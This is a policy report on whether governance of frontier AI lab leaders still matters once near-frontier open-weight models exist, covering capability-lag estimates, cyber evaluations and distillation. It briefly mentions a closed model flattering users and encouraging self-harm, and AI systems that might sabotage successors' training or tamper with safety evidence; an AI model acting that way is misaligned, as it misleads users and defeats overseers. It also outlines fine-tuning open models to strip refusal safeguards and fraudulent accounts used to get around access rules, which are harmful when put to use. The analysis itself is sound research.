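# Does governing the leaders of frontier AI labs still matter once capable open models exist?

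## The question and the terms it needs

A few companies train the most capable AI systems, and their leaders decide what to build, how carefully to test it and who can use it. Much AI safety work aims to hold these leaders accountable through boards of directors, trusts with special powers and published safety policies. Meanwhile, other developers, many of them Chinese, let anyone download models that are almost as capable. A capability that one company withholds may therefore reach the public from another developer a few months later, which raises the question of how much the conduct of any one company's leaders still matters.

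### Weights, and what downloading them allows

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and a computer then combines them with whatever a user types to work out a reply. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power (compute, for short) can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and everyone else reaches the model through the developer's service, if at all. A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to releases that include the training data and code.

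Most developers of downloadable models keep the training data and training code private, so the label "open source", which people often use, usually overstates how open these models are. James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), prefers "open distribution" in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), because anyone can run the model but nobody outside the company can see how it was made.

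Still, someone who downloads only the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of their choosing), compress it so that it needs less computing power, or connect it to other software so that it acts on its own. They can then share the altered copy. Much of this is useful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, gives the examples of researchers who need the weights to study how a model works and organisations whose sensitive data must stay on their premises. Security teams can also run such a model on their own machines to look for flaws in their software.

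Releasing a model's weights weakens its safeguards, the measures that prevent misuse. Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and replies, staff who watch for abuse, and account bans. A developer who hosts a model can also limit how fast anyone uses it, update its protections or shut it down, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, chiefly the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. A downloaded copy keeps these, but fine-tuning can remove them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In their view, enough fine-tuning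 will undo any model's protections, so tamper-resistant training can at most make the process tedious and expensive.

A developer also cannot take back the release of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the old version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined user can look for a copy that somebody else saved. This matters for judging leaders because a company can reverse a decision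 to withhold a model but not a decision to release one.

A model's size limits who can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the reporter 问舟 (2026) noted that this makes it too large for practically any single consumer machine. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That seems right but incomplete, because a person without the hardware may be able to rent the model from a company that has it, and that company then decides which protections to apply.

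### Who builds which

As of December 2026, the main closed labs are the American companies Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The leading open-weight developers are the Chinese companies Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.AI (GLM) and DeepSeek. In the year to July 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

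Frontier labs and developers of open-weight models overlap a little. OpenAI has published open-weight models, as the case above shows, and so has Meta. A "frontier lab" is any company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, so a company that publishes its models' weights can qualify. Whether Moonshot does depends on which ranking one trusts. When it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Xinhua reported that the model ranked third in overall intelligence on tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, ranked first among open-weight models but only thirteenth among all models on Agent Arena, which bases its ranking on users' real working sessions.

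### What it means to govern a lab's leaders

In this report, "lab governance" means everything that constrains the leaders of a frontier AI lab: their own integrity, oversight by a board or trust, and the commitments in a charter or policy. Anthropic provides a clear example of each.

Leaders show integrity when they could do the profitable thing and choose not to. In spring 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's leaders released it only to a small group of organisations that maintain critical software, so that those organisations could repair the flaws. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, an essay of July 2026, argues that the leaders acted on sincere beliefs, and that doing so lost them revenue and brought them into conflict with the government.

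Anthropic has an oversight body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The chief executive cannot rewrite the policy alone, since changes need the board's approval after consultation with the trust.

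One of the commitments in the same policy applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

### The replacement argument

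That condition reflects a worry which many people voiced in the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 appeared. *Moonshot's Red Queen* has a compact version of it: a lab can no longer reason that "if we don't release a capability then no one will have it." David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, drew a political moral. "The rest of the world won't play by our rules", he wrote, in a post that Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported, and he went on to argue that American restrictions would hand the race to China. Sacks was attacking regulation rather than voluntary restraint, but the reasoning carries over. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

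1. Open-weight models match the best closed models within months.
2. They can do what the withheld model could have done.
3. What matters is whether the capability exists anywhere.
4. So restraint at one lab changes little.

The opening claim is about the lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The capability gap, by contrast, is how far apart the best closed and best open models are on a given day. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about four months in general and six to seven for hacking skills. But the lag may change. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the researcher Nathan Lambert objected to treating the gap as fixed and expected the best open models to fall further behind. Whether they do depends partly on how much compute and money their developers have,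 and on whether companies remain willing to give expensive models away.

Premise 2 is easy to accept without checking because similar scores look like similar ability. The relevant evidence is performance on long, realistic tasks of the kind that led a lab to withhold its model. There is already some reason to doubt the premise. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open models trailed further behind on exercises that require chaining many steps into a complete hacking operation than on short, narrow cyber tasks. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, which takes the replacement argument seriously, also considers Kimi K3 weaker than the leading closed models on tasks that need a lot of logical reasoning.

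Premise 3 relies mostly on the phrase "exists anywhere", which equates a capability that vetted defenders have in April with one that everybody has in July. If defenders can use the months between to repair software or add other protections, then those months (the preparation time) have value of their own, and the premise is too strong. Evidence on this point includes how fast earlier dangerous technologies spread, what people did in the meantime, and the record of restricted releases like that of Mythos.

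The argument also assumes, without stating it, that the open model would arrive on the same date whatever the leading lab did. But if open developers rely partly on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to acquire some of its abilities cheaply, then a lab that keeps a model to itself may also delay the open model that would replace it. The essay on Moonshot mentions that Kimi K3 still sometimes answers to the name Claude, which its author takes as a sign of distillation. The argument's conclusion therefore depends on how much distillation contributes, which is an open question.

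Regulators and researchers already ask a similar question about releases, which is how much a model adds to the risk that existing models and tools pose. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), experts from AI labs, universities and civil society agreed that release decisions should rest on this "marginal" risk, weighed against marginal benefit. The replacement argument applies the same test to holding back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weakness that applies to both uses of the test, which is that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If five developers in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that its release changed very little. The replacement argument has the further difficulty that its baseline is often a model that doesn't exist yet, so someone has to forecast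 it.

Anthropic accepts a version of premise 3 about its own industry. Its earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that promise in its February 2026 rewrite, arguing that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers, and that a careful company that paused alone might simply let careless ones set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also gives a more practical reason. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have triggered very burdensome measures, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. Anthropic does not reach step 4, though, as it still lists measures it expects to carry out whatever other companies do.

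### Few builders, many users

In July 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in issue 465 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, that most ideas about AI policy and safety "rest on control". They assume that a small number of companies run proprietary models and that somebody can impose filters or identity checks on those companies' services. Clark thought that models like Kimi K3 would "completely change this" once their weights were released. He expected the change to do a great deal of good, including a boom in new businesses, and also to have effects that nobody can foresee.

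Four months later Anthropic's chief executive drew what looks like the opposite lesson. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that when a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, "the 'how' matters enormously". He argues that a developer's choice of safeguards determines whether someone can use a system for a cyberattack, and that the risk of people losing control of it depends on how carefully the developer trained it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei also thinks good practice spreads, because recruits and customers who prefer a responsible company put pressure on its competitors. Both men have a stake in the question, and it suits someone who builds AI to argue that the character of AI builders is decisive.

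Clark and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Clark is writing about use. Once a model's weights are public, people can run it without going through a company. Amodei is writing about who can build models, and downloading Kimi doesn't make anyone able to build it. A very large number of people could therefore use such a model while only a few companies could train one. But Amodei's point doesn't answer the sceptic's best argument, because an attacker blocked by good safeguards on one model can switch to another that has none.

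### Three kinds of outcome

Much of the disagreement comes from running together harms that work quite differently. Anthropic's table of danger thresholds happens to separate them fairly well.

Most people have in mind misuse by outsiders, in which a criminal, a terrorist group or a hostile state uses a model to break into computers or make a weapon. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree produce biological or chemical weapons. The replacement argument applies most naturally to misuse by outsiders, because the attacker doesn't care whose model it is.

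Accidents and abuses of power can happen inside a lab even if it never releases a model. They can arise from internal deployment, which is a lab's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for research and operations. Anthropic's policy describes AI systems that might sabotage the training of their successors or tamper with the evidence about their own safety. The danger may equally come from people, since employees can have access to less restricted tools than the public. The policy therefore recommends controls that bind everyone, including the chief executive, but this is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. To apply the replacement argument here, its defender would have to show that some other lab would run much the same risk at much the same time. Showing that a similar model is available for download would not be enough.

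Another concern is the pace of the frontier, meaning how quickly the most advanced systems improve. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes the possibility that AI might help compress two years of progress into one, which would bring every other danger sooner. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work and society can keep up. A competitor willing to take over the lead, whether open or closed, would threaten pacing, but a developer that trails by several months may or may not be able to take over.

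## How to measure how far open models trail closed ones

The replacement argument starts from the claim that open-weight models match closed ones within months. To measure this lag, an analyst first picks a measure of capability, such as a single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or an index that combines many. The analyst then takes an open-weight model's score and finds the day a closed model first scored at least as high. The lag is the time from that day to the day the open-weight model's developer published its weights.

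Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on 3 December 2026 with an index from the evaluator Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November.

The capability gap is measured on a single date. On 3 December, the best publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi. The lag and the gap can change independently. If Anthropic released a much stronger Claude tomorrow, the gap would widen, but Kimi would still have taken 64 days to match Fable 5.1.

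Raschka also gives 93 days for the same Kimi model. That count runs to 3 December instead of stopping when the weights came out, so it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December. The count that stops at release measures how long closed labs had a capability to themselves, while the running count measures how old the best freely available technology is. Published estimates use both, sometimes without making clear which.

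Nobody can compute the full lag behind a closed model until an open model matches it, and this can make open models look closer than they are. In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported results on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on these problems, and they still had not matched o1-preview eleven months after OpenAI released it. o1-preview was OpenAI's first "reasoning" model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Yet on Raschka's chart, DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, was only 130 days behind o1-preview.

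### Turning many tests into one scale

The measured gap often varies from test to test, so a single test can wrongly suggest that an open model has caught up. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It scored 93.1 percent on a set of competition maths problems, slightly above the 91.8 percent of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. On a hacking benchmark, however, it scored 40 percent, while GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent.

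Averaging the percentages doesn't solve the problem, because tests differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. CAISI instead uses an approach inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students from their answers to exam questions. Each AI model gets an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

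When a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), its chance of solving the task is one half, and the chance rises towards certainty as ability increases beyond difficulty. Analysts don't know either value in advance, so they find the values that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. Because they estimate difficulty as well as ability, they can compare two models that took only some of the same tests.

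On CAISI's version of this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 800 points in CAISI's tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek's model solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about six times in ten.

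Measuring ability with a single number means assuming that tasks differ only in how hard they are. A model that is excellent at maths and poor at hacking gets a score somewhere in between, which depends on the weights the analysts choose. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and maths). A regulator worried about cyberattacks might reasonably count only hacking, and CAISI also fits a separate scale for cyber ability.

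### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its own index. In October 2025 it plotted the best closed and best open scores over time and measured the distance between the two lines. The horizontal distance, which is the time lag, averaged 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch reported this average as "around 3". The vertical distance, which is the capability gap, averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap closed completely at one point in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

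The group's next estimate, published in May 2026, covered the first five months of that year and put the lag at four months and 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. This is weak evidence that the lag is widening, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and the researchers had also changed their method. For each day, they now took the best open model available and counted back to the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The count therefore includes the days spent waiting for the next open release.

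The four-month estimate also depends on the definition of "not clearly better." Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. It notes that the estimate would have been six months if it had required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher. Both rules are defensible. The more generous one makes sense when scores are noisy, but it counts many near misses as ties.

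The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro vary even more. CAISI estimated an overall lag of about eight months, because the model performed much like GPT-5. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as models only two months old. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and estimated 2.2 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills and gives two results for the model, one for short tasks and one for a long simulated attack.

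| Source | What the estimate rests on | Closest closed model | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | Benchmarks DeepSeek selected | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek, via the Council on Foreign Relations | Developer's own judgement | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
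| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated company network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and the list included two whose tasks are not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78.

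A model can look more capable than it is on a public test if developers tuned it to the test deliberately or if the test's questions got into its training data. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were roughly four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The private figure may be a little high, because people who run private tests often rent open models from hosting companies, which sometimes serve them at slightly reduced quality. Still, the gap does seem to be larger on private tests, and Epoch AI gives tuning to public tests as one reason its own estimate of a four-month gap may be too low.

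Tuning can't explain everything, because DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed GPT-5.5 on a public set of difficult hacking challenges, scoring 32 percent to GPT-5.5's 71. That set and PortBench both require long stretches of independent work and leave room for a strong model to pull ahead. Every model scored at least 90 percent on the three maths contests in the same comparison, so those tests could hardly have shown a gap. Distillation may add to the unevenness if learning from a stronger model's answers passes on some skills better than others. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on visual reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, a task far removed from code.

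Other choices make open models look worse. Elicitation, or getting the best performance out of a model, takes work. AISI did no special elicitation on the open models it tested, and it believes its results slightly underestimate them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a small example of the effect. Z.ai recommends that users ask for answers to maths problems in a particular format, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that instruction.

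Testers also have to decide how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may process before they stop it. With a limit of two million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that would take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, it could complete tasks that would take 10.5 hours, according to Lyptus Research tests reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If closed models make better use of extra tokens than open ones, a low limit hides part of the gap. AISI checked for this on its short hacking tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

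However, runs with the same token limit can differ widely in cost. AISI calculated that, at list prices, one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, someone could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times. Repeated runs help when success depends partly on luck, but not when the model gets stuck in the same place every time.

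### Hacking skills

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what it could do to other people's software, so the cyber estimates matter more to the replacement argument than the general ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. On AISI's 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, the open model GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models released four months before it. On the simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

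AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open models from 2025, so the lag on hacking had apparently narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. It was still unknown whether open models would match those jumps as quickly.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and also put its hacking skills level with a model from four months earlier. Its overall ability was further behind, at six months. Epoch AI found the opposite pattern, with a lag of four months for general ability and, in October 2026, six to seven months for cyber. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 topped the open-weight rankings by then. Part of the difference may again come from the running count. Mantell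 and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that today's best open model matches closed models "from 6-7 months ago". GLM-5.3 was already out by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed it. If Epoch counted back from October, the lag at release was closer to four or five months.

The most detailed comparison concerns Kimi K3, the model that prompted much talk of replacement in the summer of 2026. A week after its launch, the two governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, they gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent.

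On that measure Kimi K3 doesn't look very far behind. In CAISI's separate July assessment, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent on the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview 57. (GLM-5.2 scored 21 there, so the two set-ups were not identical.) But the percentage includes credit for partial progress, so it doesn't show how far Kimi K3 trails on the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average.

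The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from one success in ten attempts that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once given a way in. However, the test network had no defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The testers called their results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from the browser benchmark alone.

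They also switched off the external safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so for someone with bad intentions, the closed models' lead over Kimi K3 was smaller than these figures suggest. On some tasks, Kimi K3 may have helped such a person more.

### When the clock should start

Most estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to the public. By then the lab has usually had the model for some time, and it may have stronger ones that it never releases. Epoch AI and Raschka both say the true lag could therefore be longer than the measured one. This matters here because the replacement argument is about models that a lab holds back. The lag should be measured from the date the lab could have released the model, but outsiders rarely know that date.

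Mythos Preview is a partial exception, since Anthropic announced it in April 2026 without releasing it to the public. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. They put the gap at about five months. It is somewhat shorter if counted only to GLM-5.3's release, which came no later than August. Neither count includes the time Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it. Both also measure how long it took GLM-5.3 to show the same kind of ability, which is a lower bar than an equal score. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a competitor's model as dangerous, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how quickly that competitor caught up.

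### Whether the lag is shrinking

A chart circulating in June 2026 showed the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index falling steadily from the summer of 2024. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the line and predicted, partly as a joke, that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. But when Dborin repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's estimate, published on 3 December, used a different index from the same evaluator and put the leading open model 93 days behind.

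Long trend lines are also hard to measure because each benchmark suits only the models of a certain period. Cloutier and colleagues argue against judging all past models by one fixed set of tests. Tests hard enough for the models of 2026 were nearly impossible for those of 2023, so the early scores cluster near the bottom and small chance differences determine which model came first. The history by yaroslavvb uses an index built from a fixed set of tests, which may partly explain why it shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months in December 2024 and then falling to between 2 and 3.5 months.

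The capability gap also fluctuates from release to release. On Epoch's index it was 5 points on 1 September 2026, down from an average of 8 in the spring, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Ten weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. It beat its predecessor, Fable 5.1, by 8 points, but its lead was smaller over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the joint leaders in October according to Mantell and Stewart. Whether the gap appears to be narrowing or widening therefore depends on which week an analyst chooses. Taken together, the estimates support a lag of between two and eight months, longer on private tests and long tasks. They show no trend steady enough to justify a forecast.

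### What a few months amount to

How much ability a four-month lag represents depends on how fast closed models are improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

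If an open model matches the closed models of some months ago, current closed models have a time horizon 2^(lag / doubling time) times as long as the open model's. With a four-month lag and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio is 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2. The table also includes a slower doubling time of 5.5 months, which Mozilla fitted to earlier METR data for closed models.

| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 5.5 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months | Open model's horizon when the best closed model's is 27 hours (3.6-month doubling) |
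|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 8 months | 2.7 | 4.7 | 5.8 hours |

These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers who found lags of four, six and eight months measured them on other scales. Two estimates use the same scale for both the lag and the doubling time. Mozilla fitted a lag of 4.4 months directly to METR's data. With its slower doubling time, closed models' horizon is 1.74 times as long as open models'. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 5.7 months and that open models are also 5.7 months behind, so they can complete tasks half as long as closed models can.

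The lag can therefore stay constant while the difference in ability grows. At a ratio of 2.2, an open model falls about half an hour short of a closed model that can handle one-hour tasks, and more than 14 hours short of one that can handle 27-hour tasks. If progress speeds up, the ratio also rises. This weakens the second premise of the replacement argument, that the open model can do what the withheld model could have done. By the time it can, the lab may be withholding a model several times as capable.

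But the weaker model may still be good enough for what someone wants to do. For example, Kimi K3 failed nine times out of ten on the simulated network that would take an expert 20 hours. That failure rate would be a serious handicap for an attacker whose first failure alerts the victim, but a minor one for an attacker who can try hundreds of poorly defended companies.

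## What open models depend on, and who can widen or narrow the gap

Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the closed labs while using far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu (now better known as Z.AI), combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). More compute generally produces better models, so the followers should be well behind. Something is making up for the shortfall, and if a company or government controls it, that company or government can lengthen or shorten the lag.

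### Published methods

Some of the help comes from published research. A competitor often doesn't need the details, because once one lab shows that something works, others know where to put their effort. Within months of OpenAI's release of o1, several other labs had reasoning models, some trained with several times less compute. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Ideas also spread when researchers gossip or change employers.

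A lab decides what to publish, but it has less control over what departing staff remember. Announcing a capability also tells competitors that it is possible. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks, all its competitors learned that a language model could do this, even though almost none of them could use the model.

Epoch AI doubts that copied methods explain much of the followers' success. The richer labs read the followers' papers too, so both sides gain. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months, so any lab that waits to copy would lag by at least roughly that long. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If copying were enough, they could save most of what those experiments cost.

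### Distillation

Epoch finds distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) the most convincing explanation. When researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into smaller Qwen models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 71.5 percent for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34 percent, so there are limits to how much a small model can learn this way.

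How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. It cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on the science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on a maths test. Across broad sets of tasks, Epoch tentatively guesses that the saving is several-fold. If it were fourfold, a follower's tenfold disadvantage in compute would shrink to two and a half, which would help a lot but still leave the follower behind. Distillation requires only a modest amount of text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

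Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes Chinese labs opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around the company's access rules. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder reported the accusation in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which included no reply from Moonshot.

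The Decoder also suggested that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer copying Claude's answers would collect very few about hacking. This is plausible, but a lab that hadn't put much effort into its model's hacking ability would get the same results.

Nathan Lambert thinks distillation is real but not the major factor. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* makes this argument using Z.AI's August 2026 model, which has the same base as GLM-5.2. Z.AI says the whole improvement came from further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and gets a reward when it succeeds. Distillation, which relies on questioning a rival's model, does not provide those environments or the systems to run them at scale. But Chinese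 labs may be able to buy some of the environments, because American data companies reportedly also sell to Chinese developers.

GLM-5.3's hacking results support Lambert's view. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model card for *GLM-5.3* gives a score of 54 percent on the test of 41 Chrome flaws that the British and American testers had used on Kimi K3, up from 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Claude Fable 5 scored 78 percent. These are the developer's own figures, but a jump of that size in two months is hard to attribute to copied answers, which Anthropic's filters mostly block. Hacking is well suited to trial and error because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Distillation may matter more for skills that are harder to score.

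One reason followers might fail to keep up, according to Epoch, is that closed labs could withhold their best models, leaving followers unable to distill from them. If closed labs advanced more slowly, that might slow followers in the same way, though nobody has measured by how much. Z.AI's results suggest that followers would keep improving, but more slowly.

Lambert argues that closed labs also narrow the visible gap when they test their models for longer before release. Z.AI probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months, during which followers keep improving their own models. Lambert thinks this is probably the largest reason Chinese labs stay near the frontier. If that is right, the lag is short partly because the closed labs, which probably have much better models internally, are cautious about releasing them.

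Closed labs control distillation more directly than the other things open models depend on. They run the accounts and filters, so they can check who their customers are, look for suspicious patterns of use and hide a model's reasoning. Governments can add penalties. Lambert mentions a paper showing simple ways to extract hidden reasoning, and wonders why the American labs haven't fixed the problem instead of "running to the government".

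### Chips

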